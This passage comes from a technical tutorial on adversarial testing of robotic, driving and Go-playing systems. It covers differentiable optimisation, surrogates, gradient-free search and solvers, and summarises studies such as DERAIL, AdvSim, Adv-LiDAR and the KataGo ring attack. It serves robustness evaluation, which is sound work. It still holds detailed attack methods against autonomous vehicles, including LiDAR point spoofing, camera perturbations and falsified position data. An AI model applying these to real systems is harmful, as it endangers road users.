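(u − w)² + u²

subject to u ≤ 1. When the limit doesn't matter, the best choice is u = w/2, so its derivative with respect to w is 0.5. A request of w = 1 gives u = 0.5, and a slightly larger request gives a slightly larger acceleration.

At w = 3, the formula would give 1.5, so the limit holds u at 1. The derivative of u is now zero, because a small change in the request doesn't change the command. But the cost is (1 − 3)² + 1² = 5, and it rises at a rate of about 4 per unit of w. An attacker can therefore still follow the gradient of the cost when the command is saturated.

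Larger problems have no simple formula for the answer, but the best solution still satisfies a set of equations. Software can differentiate those equations instead of differentiating through every solver iteration, which avoids the vanishing or exploding gradients that long loops can produce.

*Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) uses this method. Its pipeline turns a short list of numbers describing a scene into an image, plans waypoints from the image, and computes the controller's cost. An adversary changes the numbers to raise the cost, while a penalty keeps the new scene close to the original.

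The three tasks were steering a simulated robot around obstacles, picking up a ball with a robot arm, and taxiing an aircraft along a runway. In the first two, the adversary moved obstacles into the robot's way. In the third, it blurred the runway's centre line as fog would.

Agarwal and Chinchali retrained the systems on the scenes. On unfamiliar test scenes, these systems had control costs 29% to 36% lower than systems retrained with ordinary image changes such as blur and brightness. This suggests that the gradient exposed weaknesses that random changes missed. The runway result is weaker evidence than the others because the image generator had already been trained on night images, and the unfamiliar test scenes were also at night.

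The method suits convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the best overall. Agarwal and Chinchali used quadratic costs, linear approximations of the robots' movement and straight-line boundaries around obstacles. Choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or right makes the problem non-convex. If a controller makes that choice first and then solves a convex problem, the derivative describes how the path changes on the chosen side but doesn't capture a switch to the other side.

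### DERAIL and the final choice of path

Bouzidi and colleagues built the DERAIL attack to make their four path-scoring planners switch between options. During the search, DERAIL replaces the choice of the highest-scoring path with a softmax average, but the evaluation uses the planner's real choice.

Each option contributes to the gradient of the average path in proportion to its current weight and to how far its path lies from the average. A dangerous path can therefore guide the attack if its score is close to the highest, but it has almost no effect if its score is very low.

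The loss has three terms, which reward driving straight ahead regardless of other traffic, drifting sideways, and changing speed abruptly. None of them requires the positions of obstacles or a record of what a human driver did.

Bouzidi and colleagues tested the planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes a plan made from recorded sensor data and simulates the car following it. They altered only the front camera image, by up to ε = 8/255 per pixel value, using 20 steps of PGD. The table compares collision rates under DERAIL with those under two attacks that maximise the planner's training loss, a general measure of its errors.

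| Planner | No attack | Plain PGD on the training loss | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

DP-Attacker, an attack first designed for robots that handle objects, used the same PGD loop and budget as DERAIL. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the loss. The gradient directions they measured support this, because DP-Attacker was the existing attack whose gradient was almost unrelated to that of a collision loss.

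But DP-Attacker also runs the planner in training mode and starts from random noise, whereas DERAIL runs it in normal operation and starts from the unaltered image. Plain PGD uses the same mode and starting point as DERAIL, so it is the cleaner comparison. DERAIL's collision rate was 14 to 29 percentage points higher than plain PGD's, so the choice of loss seems to matter a great deal.

Even DERAIL's loss isn't ideal for causing collisions. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the term that rewards abrupt speed changes, the collision rate rose for three of the four planners. For GTRS-Dense, it rose from 49% to 57% on a smaller set of scenes. Rewarding sudden slowing probably conflicts with driving into the vehicle ahead. A tester who cares about one kind of harm should try a loss that targets only that harm.

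The relaxation was also simpler than the planners it copied. For the GTRS planners, it used only the score for imitating human drivers, whereas GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense actually choose by combining that score with learned predictions of safety. A copy that included every score might reveal a greater weakness, so the 25.8% for GTRS-Dense could be too low.

To save memory, the attack on GTRS-DP cut the planner's proposals from 100 to 4 and shortened its denoising to five steps. GTRS-DP still had the highest collision rate of the four planners, so the reduced version was evidently good enough for the attack.

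The collision rates are more informative than the 100% attack success rate that Bouzidi and colleagues also report for every planner, because that rate counts any fall in the driving score as a success. By that standard, an attack on DiffusionDrive's image encoder succeeded 44% of the time, although the average driving score didn't fall.

They also tried pasting a single patch onto the image of a nearby vehicle and reusing it across the scenes of a drive. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. Finding one pattern that works across many scenes is harder than finding a new perturbation for each image.

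Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding a safety filter after the final choice. NAVSIM tests a single plan in recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so these results don't show whether the planner would correct itself from the next image.

### Training a surrogate

A tester can train a surrogate by recording the module's inputs and outputs and fitting a network to them. This works even if the module is a simulator or a program whose source code is unavailable.

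The training inputs limit what the surrogate can learn. For example, the toy car with the extra rule brakes if the score drops by more than 0.3 between frames. The score may never drop that fast in ordinary driving, in which case a surrogate trained only on such driving would learn the threshold at 0.5 but miss the extra rule. The one-step attack that lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.43 would then succeed against the surrogate, but the real car would brake.

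A tester can correct the surrogate by adding the failed attack to its training data, labeled with the real car's response, and retraining it. After several rounds, the surrogate should become more accurate on the kinds of inputs the attacks produce.

Another planner of the same kind is usually a poor surrogate. Bouzidi and colleagues computed a perturbation on one planner and applied it unchanged to the others. It had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family, and only a small effect within the family. For example, a perturbation made for GTRS-DP lowered the driving score of GTRS-Dense from 0.86 to 0.78. These two planners share an image network and process camera images the same way, while DiffusionDrive uses a different network and a lower resolution.

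In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate from parts of the target planner. They wanted to find movements of another vehicle that would make a particular planner crash, then use those scenes to improve it. Their targets were DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, which both plan from camera images.

A change in the other vehicle's path affects the planner only through the camera images. The obstacle was that the gradient would have to pass through a program that generates realistic video. Rendering one 5.4-second scene takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and a single attack needs around sixty attempts.

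To build the surrogate, Seyam and colleagues copied the planning head, the last part of the planner, and froze its weights. They then placed a small network called an adapter in front of it. The adapter computes the head's input features from the true positions of vehicles and lanes instead of from camera images. It has 0.83 million trainable parameters, compared with 86 million in SparseDrive and 92 million in DiffusionDrive.

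They trained the adapter on recorded drives with a loss of two parts:

loss = ‖features from the adapter − features from the planner‖² + 0.1 · ‖path from the surrogate − path from the planner‖²

The adapter had to reproduce both the head's inputs and its decisions. DiffusionDrive's head chooses among several paths, so this choice also had to be softened to obtain a gradient.

The attack adjusts the other vehicle's acceleration and steering at every moment. Its loss draws the vehicle towards the path the surrogate plans and makes the two vehicles arrive at the same time. Further terms keep it on the road and within realistic limits. A search procedure sorts the results by approach angle and timing, so the attacks don't all repeat the same crash.

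Seyam and colleagues rejected the 15% of attacks that left the car no way to escape. They rendered only the final 50 scenes for each planner and used the escape route as the correct answer in training. For each planner, the search took about 30 GPU-hours and rendering the final scenes took another 70. They estimate that even a gradient-free search that ran the real planner would have needed about 4,300 GPU-hours, because every candidate would require a new video.

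They then fine-tuned each planner's head and measured collision rates in NeuroNCAP, which simulates imminent crashes. The hand-scripted scenes placed a stationary or oncoming vehicle on the car's route.

| Scenes used for fine-tuning | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted by hand | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Generated against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Generated against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

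Each planner improved most on the scenes generated against itself. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points with its own scenes but by only 6.7 with SparseDrive's. The choice of scenes mattered less for SparseDrive. The surrogates' gradients therefore seem to carry information about the targeted planner as well as about dangerous traffic in general, although two planners are a small sample.

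Part of the advantage over scripted scenes came from better training answers. When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes but replaced the training answers with escape routes from their own method, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. The further fall to 19.2% came from the attacks.

This surrogate assumes that the planner perceives the scene correctly. That is reasonable for an attack through traffic, since the planners had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions. The surrogate would be useless to an attacker who alters camera images, because the adapter never receives an image.

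### Checking the copy against the original

After finding attacks on a copy, a tester should rerun them all on the real system and report both success rates. Suppose an attack succeeds on the copy in 90 of 100 scenes, and 60 of those inputs also work on the real system. The success rate on the real system is then 60%, and a third of the inputs that worked on the copy have failed. The ten inputs that failed on the copy are worth running too, because some of them may work on the real system.

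Checking that the copy agrees with the rules on ordinary inputs isn't enough. The attack searches for inputs that lower its loss, and either an error in the copy or a real weakness in the system can lower it. The search may therefore lead to inputs where the copy is wrong, even if they are rare.

Seyam and colleagues compared their surrogates with the real planners on 5,119 recorded samples. On average, the surrogate's path differed from the planner's by 0.62 metres for SparseDrive and 0.64 metres for DiffusionDrive. The planners' paths differed from the human drivers' paths by about as much. When a surrogate predicted a collision, the real planner also collided 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive, although collisions occurred in only about 1.5% of the samples. The surrogates missed more than 40% of the planners' collisions.

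Missed collisions are a serious fault when the surrogate is used to judge whether a planner is safe, because a search on the surrogate could find no collisions even though the planner can still crash in many ways. They matter less when the goal is to find dangerous scenes, since they only leave some weaknesses hidden.

In the 50 rendered attack scenes, the original SparseDrive collided with the attacking vehicle in 32 and the original DiffusionDrive in 26. These figures don't show exactly how much less often the attacks succeeded on the original models than on the surrogate, because the search kept the attacks that came closest to the car, and some of those may have been near misses on the surrogate too.

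In LiDAR-Adv, Cao and colleagues optimised one object to stay hidden at nine positions at once, and neither the soft copy nor Apollo's real code detected it at any of them. Optimising for several positions may have helped the attack carry over to the real code, because an object that depends on a small error in the copy is unlikely to stay hidden at all nine.

If many attacks fail on the original, the tester can compare the outputs of the copy and the real rule at each step of the search to see where they differ. The tester may be able to fix the mismatch by sharpening a relaxation or by adding the failed inputs to a surrogate's training data. The tester can also use the real rule on the forward pass and the copy only for its derivative, which turns the attack into BPDA.

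## Searching without gradients and attacking the rules directly

A gradient-free attack runs the real rules, so it can't end on an input that fools only a copy of them. Its main drawback is the number of runs it needs.

### Estimating a gradient from outputs

An attacker who sees only outputs can still estimate a gradient. Using central differences, the attacker runs the system once with one input number raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h, then divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so one gradient takes 301,056 runs. At 30 seconds per run in a driving simulator, a single step of PGD would take more than 100 days.

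Central differences also fail on step functions. Suppose the toy car's speed v is 0 when it brakes and 10 when it doesn't. At x = (1, 0.5), the car still brakes if either input rises or falls by 0.01, so both estimated partial derivatives are zero, like the exact ones.

Gaussian smoothing repairs this by averaging the speed over random inputs around x:

F(x) = E[v(x + σu)]

Here E is the average, u is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets how far the draws spread. F has a slope even where v is flat, because moving x towards the harmful region raises the share of draws that land in it. Its gradient is

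∇F(x) = (1/σ) · E[v(x + σu) · u]

To estimate this gradient, the attacker runs the system on a sample of draws of u, multiplies each output by its u, averages the products and divides by σ.

With σ = 0.5, about 9% of the draws land in the harmful region, and the gradient is about (−2.9, 1.45), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂. One signed step of 0.6 reaches (0.4, 1.1), where the car doesn't brake. With 100 draws, the signs for both inputs are right about 99% of the time. Some of these draws lie outside the perturbation budget, but only the final input has to stay inside it.

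With σ = 0.1, about one draw in 10¹¹ lands in the harmful region. Any sample of practical size would contain only zeros, so the estimate would also be zero.

Smoothing doesn't save effort in this example, since uniform random sampling needs only 64 tries on average. It also doesn't solve the problem of many inputs by itself. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are each the average of 50 sensor readings. If the attacker adds independent noise with σ = 0.5 to every reading, most of it cancels out in the averages, and the hit rate falls from 9% to about one in 10²¹. If the attacker instead shifts all the readings in each group by the same random amount, only two numbers vary and the hit rate returns to 9%.

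### Searching over a few meaningful parameters

For the same reason, testers of driving systems often search over a few meaningful parameters, such as the position of a mark on the road or when another car brakes, instead of pixels. This also makes it easier to keep every candidate physically possible.

Evolutionary search runs the system on a population of candidates, keeps the best, and creates the next generation by combining and randomly changing them. It only needs to rank the candidates, so jumps in the system's output don't interfere with it. But if every candidate gets the same score, the search has no basis for choosing which to keep.

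Bayesian optimisation is designed to get more information from each run. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts a score for any untested candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A common rule is to test next the candidate with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far.

Suppose the best score so far is 5. The model predicts 5.5 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is 0.50 for A and 0.76 for B, so the search tries B, although B's predicted score is lower.

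Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, used this method to place painted black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. Their target was an end-to-end network, not a hybrid system, but they faced the same difficulty with a yes-or-no outcome. If the search only records whether a driving infraction happened, a near miss scores no better than a perfect drive. They instead used graded objectives, such as the sum of the steering angles or the car's distance from its normal path. Each simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds, so it was worth choosing each new candidate carefully.

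Reinforcement learning suits an attacker who can act repeatedly and respond to the system's behaviour. The attacker trains a policy, usually a network that chooses an action in each situation, and rewards it for causing harm. Training usually takes many runs, but the finished policy can react to situations that a fixed input wasn't designed for.

### AdvSim and the movements of other vehicles

*AdvSim*, by Wang, Pun and colleagues, searches for traffic that makes a self-driving system crash. It starts from recorded drives and changes the path of one nearby vehicle. The search sets that vehicle's acceleration and rate of change in curvature at each moment, and can also shift its starting state. A simple motion model turns these values into a path.

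The attack then replaces the path with the closest one from a set of physically feasible paths. None of these paths collides with another road user or with the route the human driver originally took, so the self-driving car always has a safe route.

Each run has four steps:

1. Move the vehicle along the new path.
2. Update the recorded LiDAR data, removing the vehicle's old points, adding new ones and correcting what it hides from view.
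3. Run the complete driving system on the updated data to get a five-second plan.
4. Score the plan for collisions and for its distance from the human driver's route, then use the score to choose the next candidate.

The system receives sensor data instead of the true positions of objects, so the search can exploit errors in detection, forecasting and planning together. In several examples, the car hit a road user whose path the attack had not changed.

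Wang, Pun and colleagues tested four systems. IL maps sensor data directly to a path, while NMP and P3 are end-to-end planners that also produce readable intermediate results. PLT is a modular system whose planner combines interpretable safety costs with learned weights.

| System | Collisions in original scenes | Collisions in AdvSim scenes |
|---|---|---|
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
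| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

On average, the rate rose from about 14% to 33%. The rates in the original scenes were high partly because the researchers selected scenes with the most potential for collisions. The test was also open-loop, so the car followed its five-second plan without correcting it.

The researchers compared several search methods on P3. NES is a form of the smoothed gradient estimate, and Bandit-TD is a variant that reuses information from earlier steps.

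| Search method | Runs per scene | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 8.5% |
| Random search | 100 | 14.7% |
| Bandit-TD | 100 | 14.6% |
| NES | 400 | 19.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |

Bayesian optimisation found the most collisions with the fewest runs. Wang, Pun and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters and to an objective function that doesn't change smoothly with them, which makes gradients hard to estimate. The ranking might change in a problem with thousands of inputs.

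The choice of objective mattered as much. When the search minimised only the closest distance to the self-driving car, the collision rate was 13.5%, compared with 32.0% for the researchers' own objective.

Giving the attacker more vehicles eventually lowered the success rate, from 33.5% with two vehicles to 26.9% with five. In principle, an attacker who controls five vehicles can do everything that an attacker who controls two can, so the drop probably reflects a harder search rather than a safer car. Wang, Pun and colleagues suggest that they sampled too few feasible paths for several vehicles at once. Testing only the five-vehicle attack would have underestimated the danger.

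The scenes were also specific to their target. PLT collided in 31.6% of the scenes generated against it but in 14.5% of those generated against NMP.

### Adv-LiDAR and a gradient that needed a good start

A search can also combine sampling with gradients. Adv-LiDAR, the attack in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, is meant to make Apollo detect a nonexistent obstacle a few metres ahead. The attacker uses a laser to add a small number of false points to the LiDAR data. In indoor experiments, the researchers could reliably place about 60 points, whereas a real vehicle nearby can return around a thousand.

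Adding points without regard to Apollo's software failed. The researchers replayed recorded false points at 100 angles around the car and tried 100 random patterns, but none made Apollo detect an obstacle.

They then built an objective around the two filters in Apollo's clustering code. One tests each cell's objectness, the estimated probability that it belongs to an obstacle. The other tests a cluster's average positiveness, the network's confidence in the detection. The objective combines the two scores for every cell:

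L = Σ (1 − positiveness · objectness) · M

The weight M is greatest where the attacker wants the obstacle. Lowering L raises both scores there, so the false cluster is more likely to pass both filters. L includes the outputs the thresholds apply to, but not the thresholds themselves.

The attacker could adjust the false points only as a group. The search had three parameters, which rotated the group around the car, moved it nearer or farther, and scaled its height. The researchers wrote a differentiable version of the step that merges the false points with the real ones, so they had a gradient for all three parameters.

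The gradient was still a poor guide to the best position. The loss, plotted against rotation and distance, was bumpy at a small scale and almost flat at a large one. An optimiser with small steps stopped in a nearby dip, and one with large steps followed slopes that were mostly unrelated to the best position.

The researchers addressed this by starting the optimiser from a grid of rotations and distances that covered the target area. Sampling found a promising region, and the gradient improved the result within it. On 300 frames from a recorded drive, the combined method raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%, averaged over attacks with different numbers of points. The often quoted success rate of about 75% applies only to attacks with 60 points, the most the researchers could place reliably.

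Apollo's preprocessing helped the attack. It loses height information when it flattens the point cloud into a grid, so reflections from the ground can become part of the false obstacle. In one case, the attacker added 20 points and Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283 points.

The researchers got these results by merging false points into recorded data. They didn't aim a laser at a moving car, so the success rates don't reflect how hard that is.

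### KataGo and the cost of modelling a search

In Go-playing programs, the rule-based module is a planning algorithm that calls the network many times. The game's two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Ordinary code uses these outputs to search a tree of possible continuations before picking a move. The amount of search is measured in visits, where each visit is one pass down the tree.

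Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat KataGo, with training games against a frozen copy of it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights or compute gradients through it.

A randomly initialised adversary loses almost every game, so it learns very little from wins and losses. The researchers therefore trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved to stronger versions, and later to versions with more search. KataGo's training method also includes extra prediction tasks, which let the adversary learn about the game from its defeats.

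The adversary searches ahead too, so it has to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers tried two main ways of doing this:

- A-MCTS-S leaves out KataGo's search and draws each reply from the network's suggested moves. It is cheap but models a weaker player than the real one.
- A-MCTS-R runs KataGo's full search for every predicted reply. It models the opponent exactly but multiplies the cost by the number of visits KataGo uses. Against a version with 4,096 visits per move, it would cost about 4,096 times as much.

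The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. When KataGo searched even a little, with 8 visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games using A-MCTS-R, which models KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% using A-MCTS-S, which ignores that search.

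Wang, Gleave and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that the rule made KataGo robust.

Another adversary, trained against the version of KataGo with the passing rule, lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is far stronger than any human player. Without the passing rule, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move.

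For this attack, the model that needed less compute was good enough. A-MCTS-R gave no improvement at up to 128 victim visits, and beyond that it took too much compute to test properly. KataGo's search uses the network to judge positions, so the network's mistakes can carry over into the search. In most lost games, KataGo predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but not enough to make KataGo safe.

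The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it regained part of its success after further training against the new version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The table gives the win rate of one ring attack trained or retrained against each version. These rates are usually higher when the program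 searches less.

| Version attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Every version remained vulnerable, but the defences can't be ranked by these rates because the attacks differed in training time and starting point. After the nine rounds, the final program usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. However, a new adversary, trained against the final program with 26% as much computation as the defence, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

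The attacks also exposed new weaknesses. One adversary, which made the December 2023 version disastrously give away two stones, won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search. Another won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program from the nine-round defence, but only 4% at 4,096. The rule-based search therefore gave some protection, though how much depended on the attack.

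### Perception errors that look harmless

A tester can look for network outputs that would make the rules fail, instead of trying to fool the network. In the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, the detectors made many errors, but the car still stopped. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, found the reverse case, in which near-perfect perception leads to a crash.

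The experiments covered two planners in five CARLA scenarios. One planner finds its path by optimisation, while the other follows a set path and adjusts its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. The attack could hide any vehicle from the planner at any moment, or shift the vehicle's reported position and orientation. The aim was to cause a collision while keeping the perception score as high as possible.

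Small random errors would rarely cause a crash, so a search that started from perfect perception would have no success to build on. The researchers started from a large error instead:

1. Hide one vehicle for the whole drive and check whether the car crashes.
2. If it does, use bisection to shorten the time for which the vehicle is hidden. Bisection repeatedly halves the range that contains the point where the crash disappears.
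3. Restore some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and orientation.
4. Keep the change if the car still crashes and the perception score has risen, then return to step 3.

This is a boundary search because it starts with an input that causes the harmful outcome and moves towards the unaltered input while still causing that outcome. It can work even though the crash is a yes-or-no outcome, because the perception score gives a graded measure of progress.

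In a left-turn scenario, the search began with 48 missed detections and ended with one. The remaining 389 detections had an average position error of 6 centimetres, and the perception score was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the attacks scored higher than 99% of the results from BEVFusion, a leading detector, on recorded drives. The simplest scenario, following another car, was the hardest to attack, with a best score of 0.81 and 148 missed detections.

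The timing of the errors explains the difference between the score and the outcome. The search concentrated them in moments when the car was close to another vehicle. It also misled the tracker by shifting a vehicle's reported position a little further in successive frames. Such errors barely change an average over the whole drive.

Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system beforehand so that it never crashed in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. A failure with a 1% chance of occurring in each sample would still not appear in any of the 100 samples 37% of the time.

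The failures were also isolated, since many of the crashes disappeared when the researchers added random changes to the errors, while the perception score stayed high. Such failures may therefore be rare in ordinary driving, but an attacker looks for them deliberately. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could produce these exact errors by changing the road or the camera image. To find out, a tester would have to use these errors as targets for an attack on the detector.

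### Making the planner's problem harder to solve

Some planners search for the path with the lowest cost by improving an initial guess step by step. In *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) studied an attacker who makes this calculation difficult. The planner minimises

f(x, a) = w_d · J_d(x) + w_c · J_c(x, a)

where x describes the path, J_d rewards smoothness and other desired qualities, J_c penalises closeness to obstacles, and the weights w_d and w_c set their importance. The positions of the obstacles, a, include the attacker's own robot. By moving, the attacker changes the function that the planner has to minimise.

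The difficulty of the problem depends partly on its condition number, the ratio between the greatest and smallest curvature of the cost around the solution. For example, the cost x²/2 + 50y² has a curvature of 1 in the x direction and 100 in the y direction, so its condition number is 100. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 removes the error in y in one step but removes only 1% of the remaining error in x per step. It needs about 460 steps to reduce the error in x to a hundredth of its initial value. If both curvatures were 1, a step size of 1 would solve the problem in one step. A robot has to replan within a fraction of a second, so an answer that takes hundreds of extra steps may arrive too late.

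The attacker can't see the planner's cost function, so Vemprala and Kapoor relied on the target's movement instead. If the attacker's position makes the target turn sharply away from its normal course, the planner's solution is probably sensitive to small changes, which suggests a high condition number. They first used Bayesian optimisation to find such positions, then replaced it in the main experiments with a faster formula based on how quickly the target was turning.

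The researchers targeted two planners for quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, and ran one of the planners with two different solvers. They ran 100 trials of each combination in a simulated space crowded with obstacles, with both default and more cautious settings.

| Planner and solver | Settings | Reached the goal without attacker | Reached the goal with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, BFGS | Default | 98% | 10% |
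| Loco, BFGS | Cautious | 99% | 53% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Default | 84% | 11% |
| Fast, L-BFGS | Cautious | 100% | 52% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Default | 88% | 16% |
| Fast, SLSQP | Cautious | 100% | 44% |

Most failures were collisions with fixed obstacles, and at most 8% of trials ended in a collision with the attacker. When another robot flew along a random straight line, the target reached its goal 90% of the time, so the attacker's choice of position was important.

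It is less clear that a high condition number caused the crashes. In the Loco planner, the condition number rose sharply only at some moments during an attack. The attacker could also trap the target between obstacles, where the solver settles on a bad path that no small change improves. In a space with few obstacles, the solvers needed more steps but collisions were rare, so the surroundings also mattered.

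### Overcautious stops

Safety rules can make it easier for an attacker to stop a car unnecessarily. In simulation, Adv-LiDAR's false obstacle caused Apollo to brake from 43 kilometres per hour to a standstill within a second. In another scenario, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green. Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if the obstacle is at least 15 metres away. The false obstacle was closer, so the planner had no permitted way past it.

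In *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues attacked OpenPlanner 2.5, which is part of a shuttle programme on European roads, and measured both crashes and unnecessary braking. The planner generates several parallel paths and picks the one with the lowest weighted sum of five penalties, which cover departure from the central path, changes of path, sideways and lengthwise collision risk, and visibility.

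The attacker in this study has access to the car's internal network and falsifies the car's own reported position while the car overtakes another vehicle. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each fixed sideways shift in position and compared them with 300 normal runs.

| Sideways shift | Completed safely | Collision | Emergency braking in the passing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% | 19% |
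| Small, about 20 to 25 cm | 24% | 24% | 34% |
| Medium | 2% | 5% | 81% |
| Large, about 1 m | 0% | 13% | 74% |

The smallest shift caused the most collisions, while larger ones mainly made the car brake in the passing lane. A tester who counted only collisions would have ranked the medium shift as almost harmless. But the planner completed barely half of the normal runs safely, so these figures may not apply to a more mature design.

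A tester searching for overcautious stops needs a rule for deciding when a stop is unnecessary. One option is to add only objects that leave the car's lane clear, and to record a failure if the car completes the route without them but stops when they are present. The tester still has to check that a careful human driver would have continued, because stopping for a pedestrian at the kerb may be reasonable.

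The search also needs a graded objective, which can be derived from the planner's code. Suppose the car stops if an object is less than 15 metres ahead and less than 1 metre from its path. An object 12 metres ahead and 1.6 metres to the side misses the second condition by 0.6 metres. Moving it to 1.3 metres doesn't change the car's behaviour but halves that gap. A search that minimises the gap can measure progress on every run, even though the car either stops or doesn't.

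### Solving the rules exactly

When the set of rules is small, a tester can use a solver instead of trial and error. The tester writes the rules, the perturbation budget and the harmful outcome as constraints, and the solver looks for an input that satisfies all of them.

The toy car brakes if 2·x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, which is equivalent to a score of at least 0.5. From x = (1, 0.5), the lowest value the attacker can reach with a budget of ε is 2·(1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε), or 1.5 − 3ε. This is negative only if ε > 0.5. The solver would therefore find a harmful input for ε = 0.6. For ε = 0.4, it would report that none exists, which no number of failed searches could establish.

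Researchers have used this approach to attack ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests and returns a score, and an ensemble adds the scores of many trees. The total is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. But each step depends on the yes-or-no results of simple tests, which a solver can handle.

Suppose two trees replace the toy detector. Tree A returns 2 if x₁ ≥ 0.7 and −1 otherwise. Tree B returns −2 if x₂ ≥ 0.9 and 1 otherwise. The car brakes if the sum of the two outputs is at least 0.

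Let a be 1 if x₁ ≥ 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if x₂ ≥ 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The total is (3a − 1) + (1 − 3b), or 3a − 3b, which is negative only when a = 0 and b = 1. Starting from (1, 0.5), the attacker has to lower x₁ by slightly more than 0.3 and raise x₂ by 0.4, so the smallest sufficient budget is 0.4. Making only one of these changes lowers the total to 0, and the car still brakes. An attacker who varied one input at a time and could observe only whether the car brakes would therefore see no difference.

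Larger trees need a variable for each threshold and each possible result. Further constraints ensure that every tree returns exactly one result and that this result matches the answers leading to it. The solver can then minimise the size of the change. This problem is called a mixed-integer linear programme because some variables are whole numbers and all the constraints are linear.

The same method can encode rounding, counting and if-then branches, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no variables already allow about a billion. Solvers can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the time they take still grows exponentially. A complete driving system with a large neural network is usually far too large for them to solve.

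A tester can still use a solver on the rules alone and a different attack on the network. For the toy car that also brakes when the score drops by more than 0.3 between frames, a solver would find the two-frame attack described earlier and the range of first-frame scores that makes it work. This gives the tester the timing, which the detector's gradient can't provide. The tester can then use that gradient to reach the required scores.

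The solver's answer applies only to the rules as the tester encoded them. If the real code contains another branch or rounds a number differently, the proposed attack may fail, or an attack may exist where the solver found none. The tester should run every solution on the real system. When the solver finds no solution, there is no input to run, so the tester has to compare the constraints with the code.

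## Telling a robust system from a failed attack

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the harmful input again. A low success rate is harder to check because it depends on the quality of the search as well as on the system. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) argues that a system should count as vulnerable until the evidence shows otherwise. The tester therefore has to test the attack before drawing conclusions about the system. It is sensible to start with comparisons that need only a few extra runs, then examine the pipeline's parts separately, and finally plant a weakness that the attack ought to find.

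### Five warning signs

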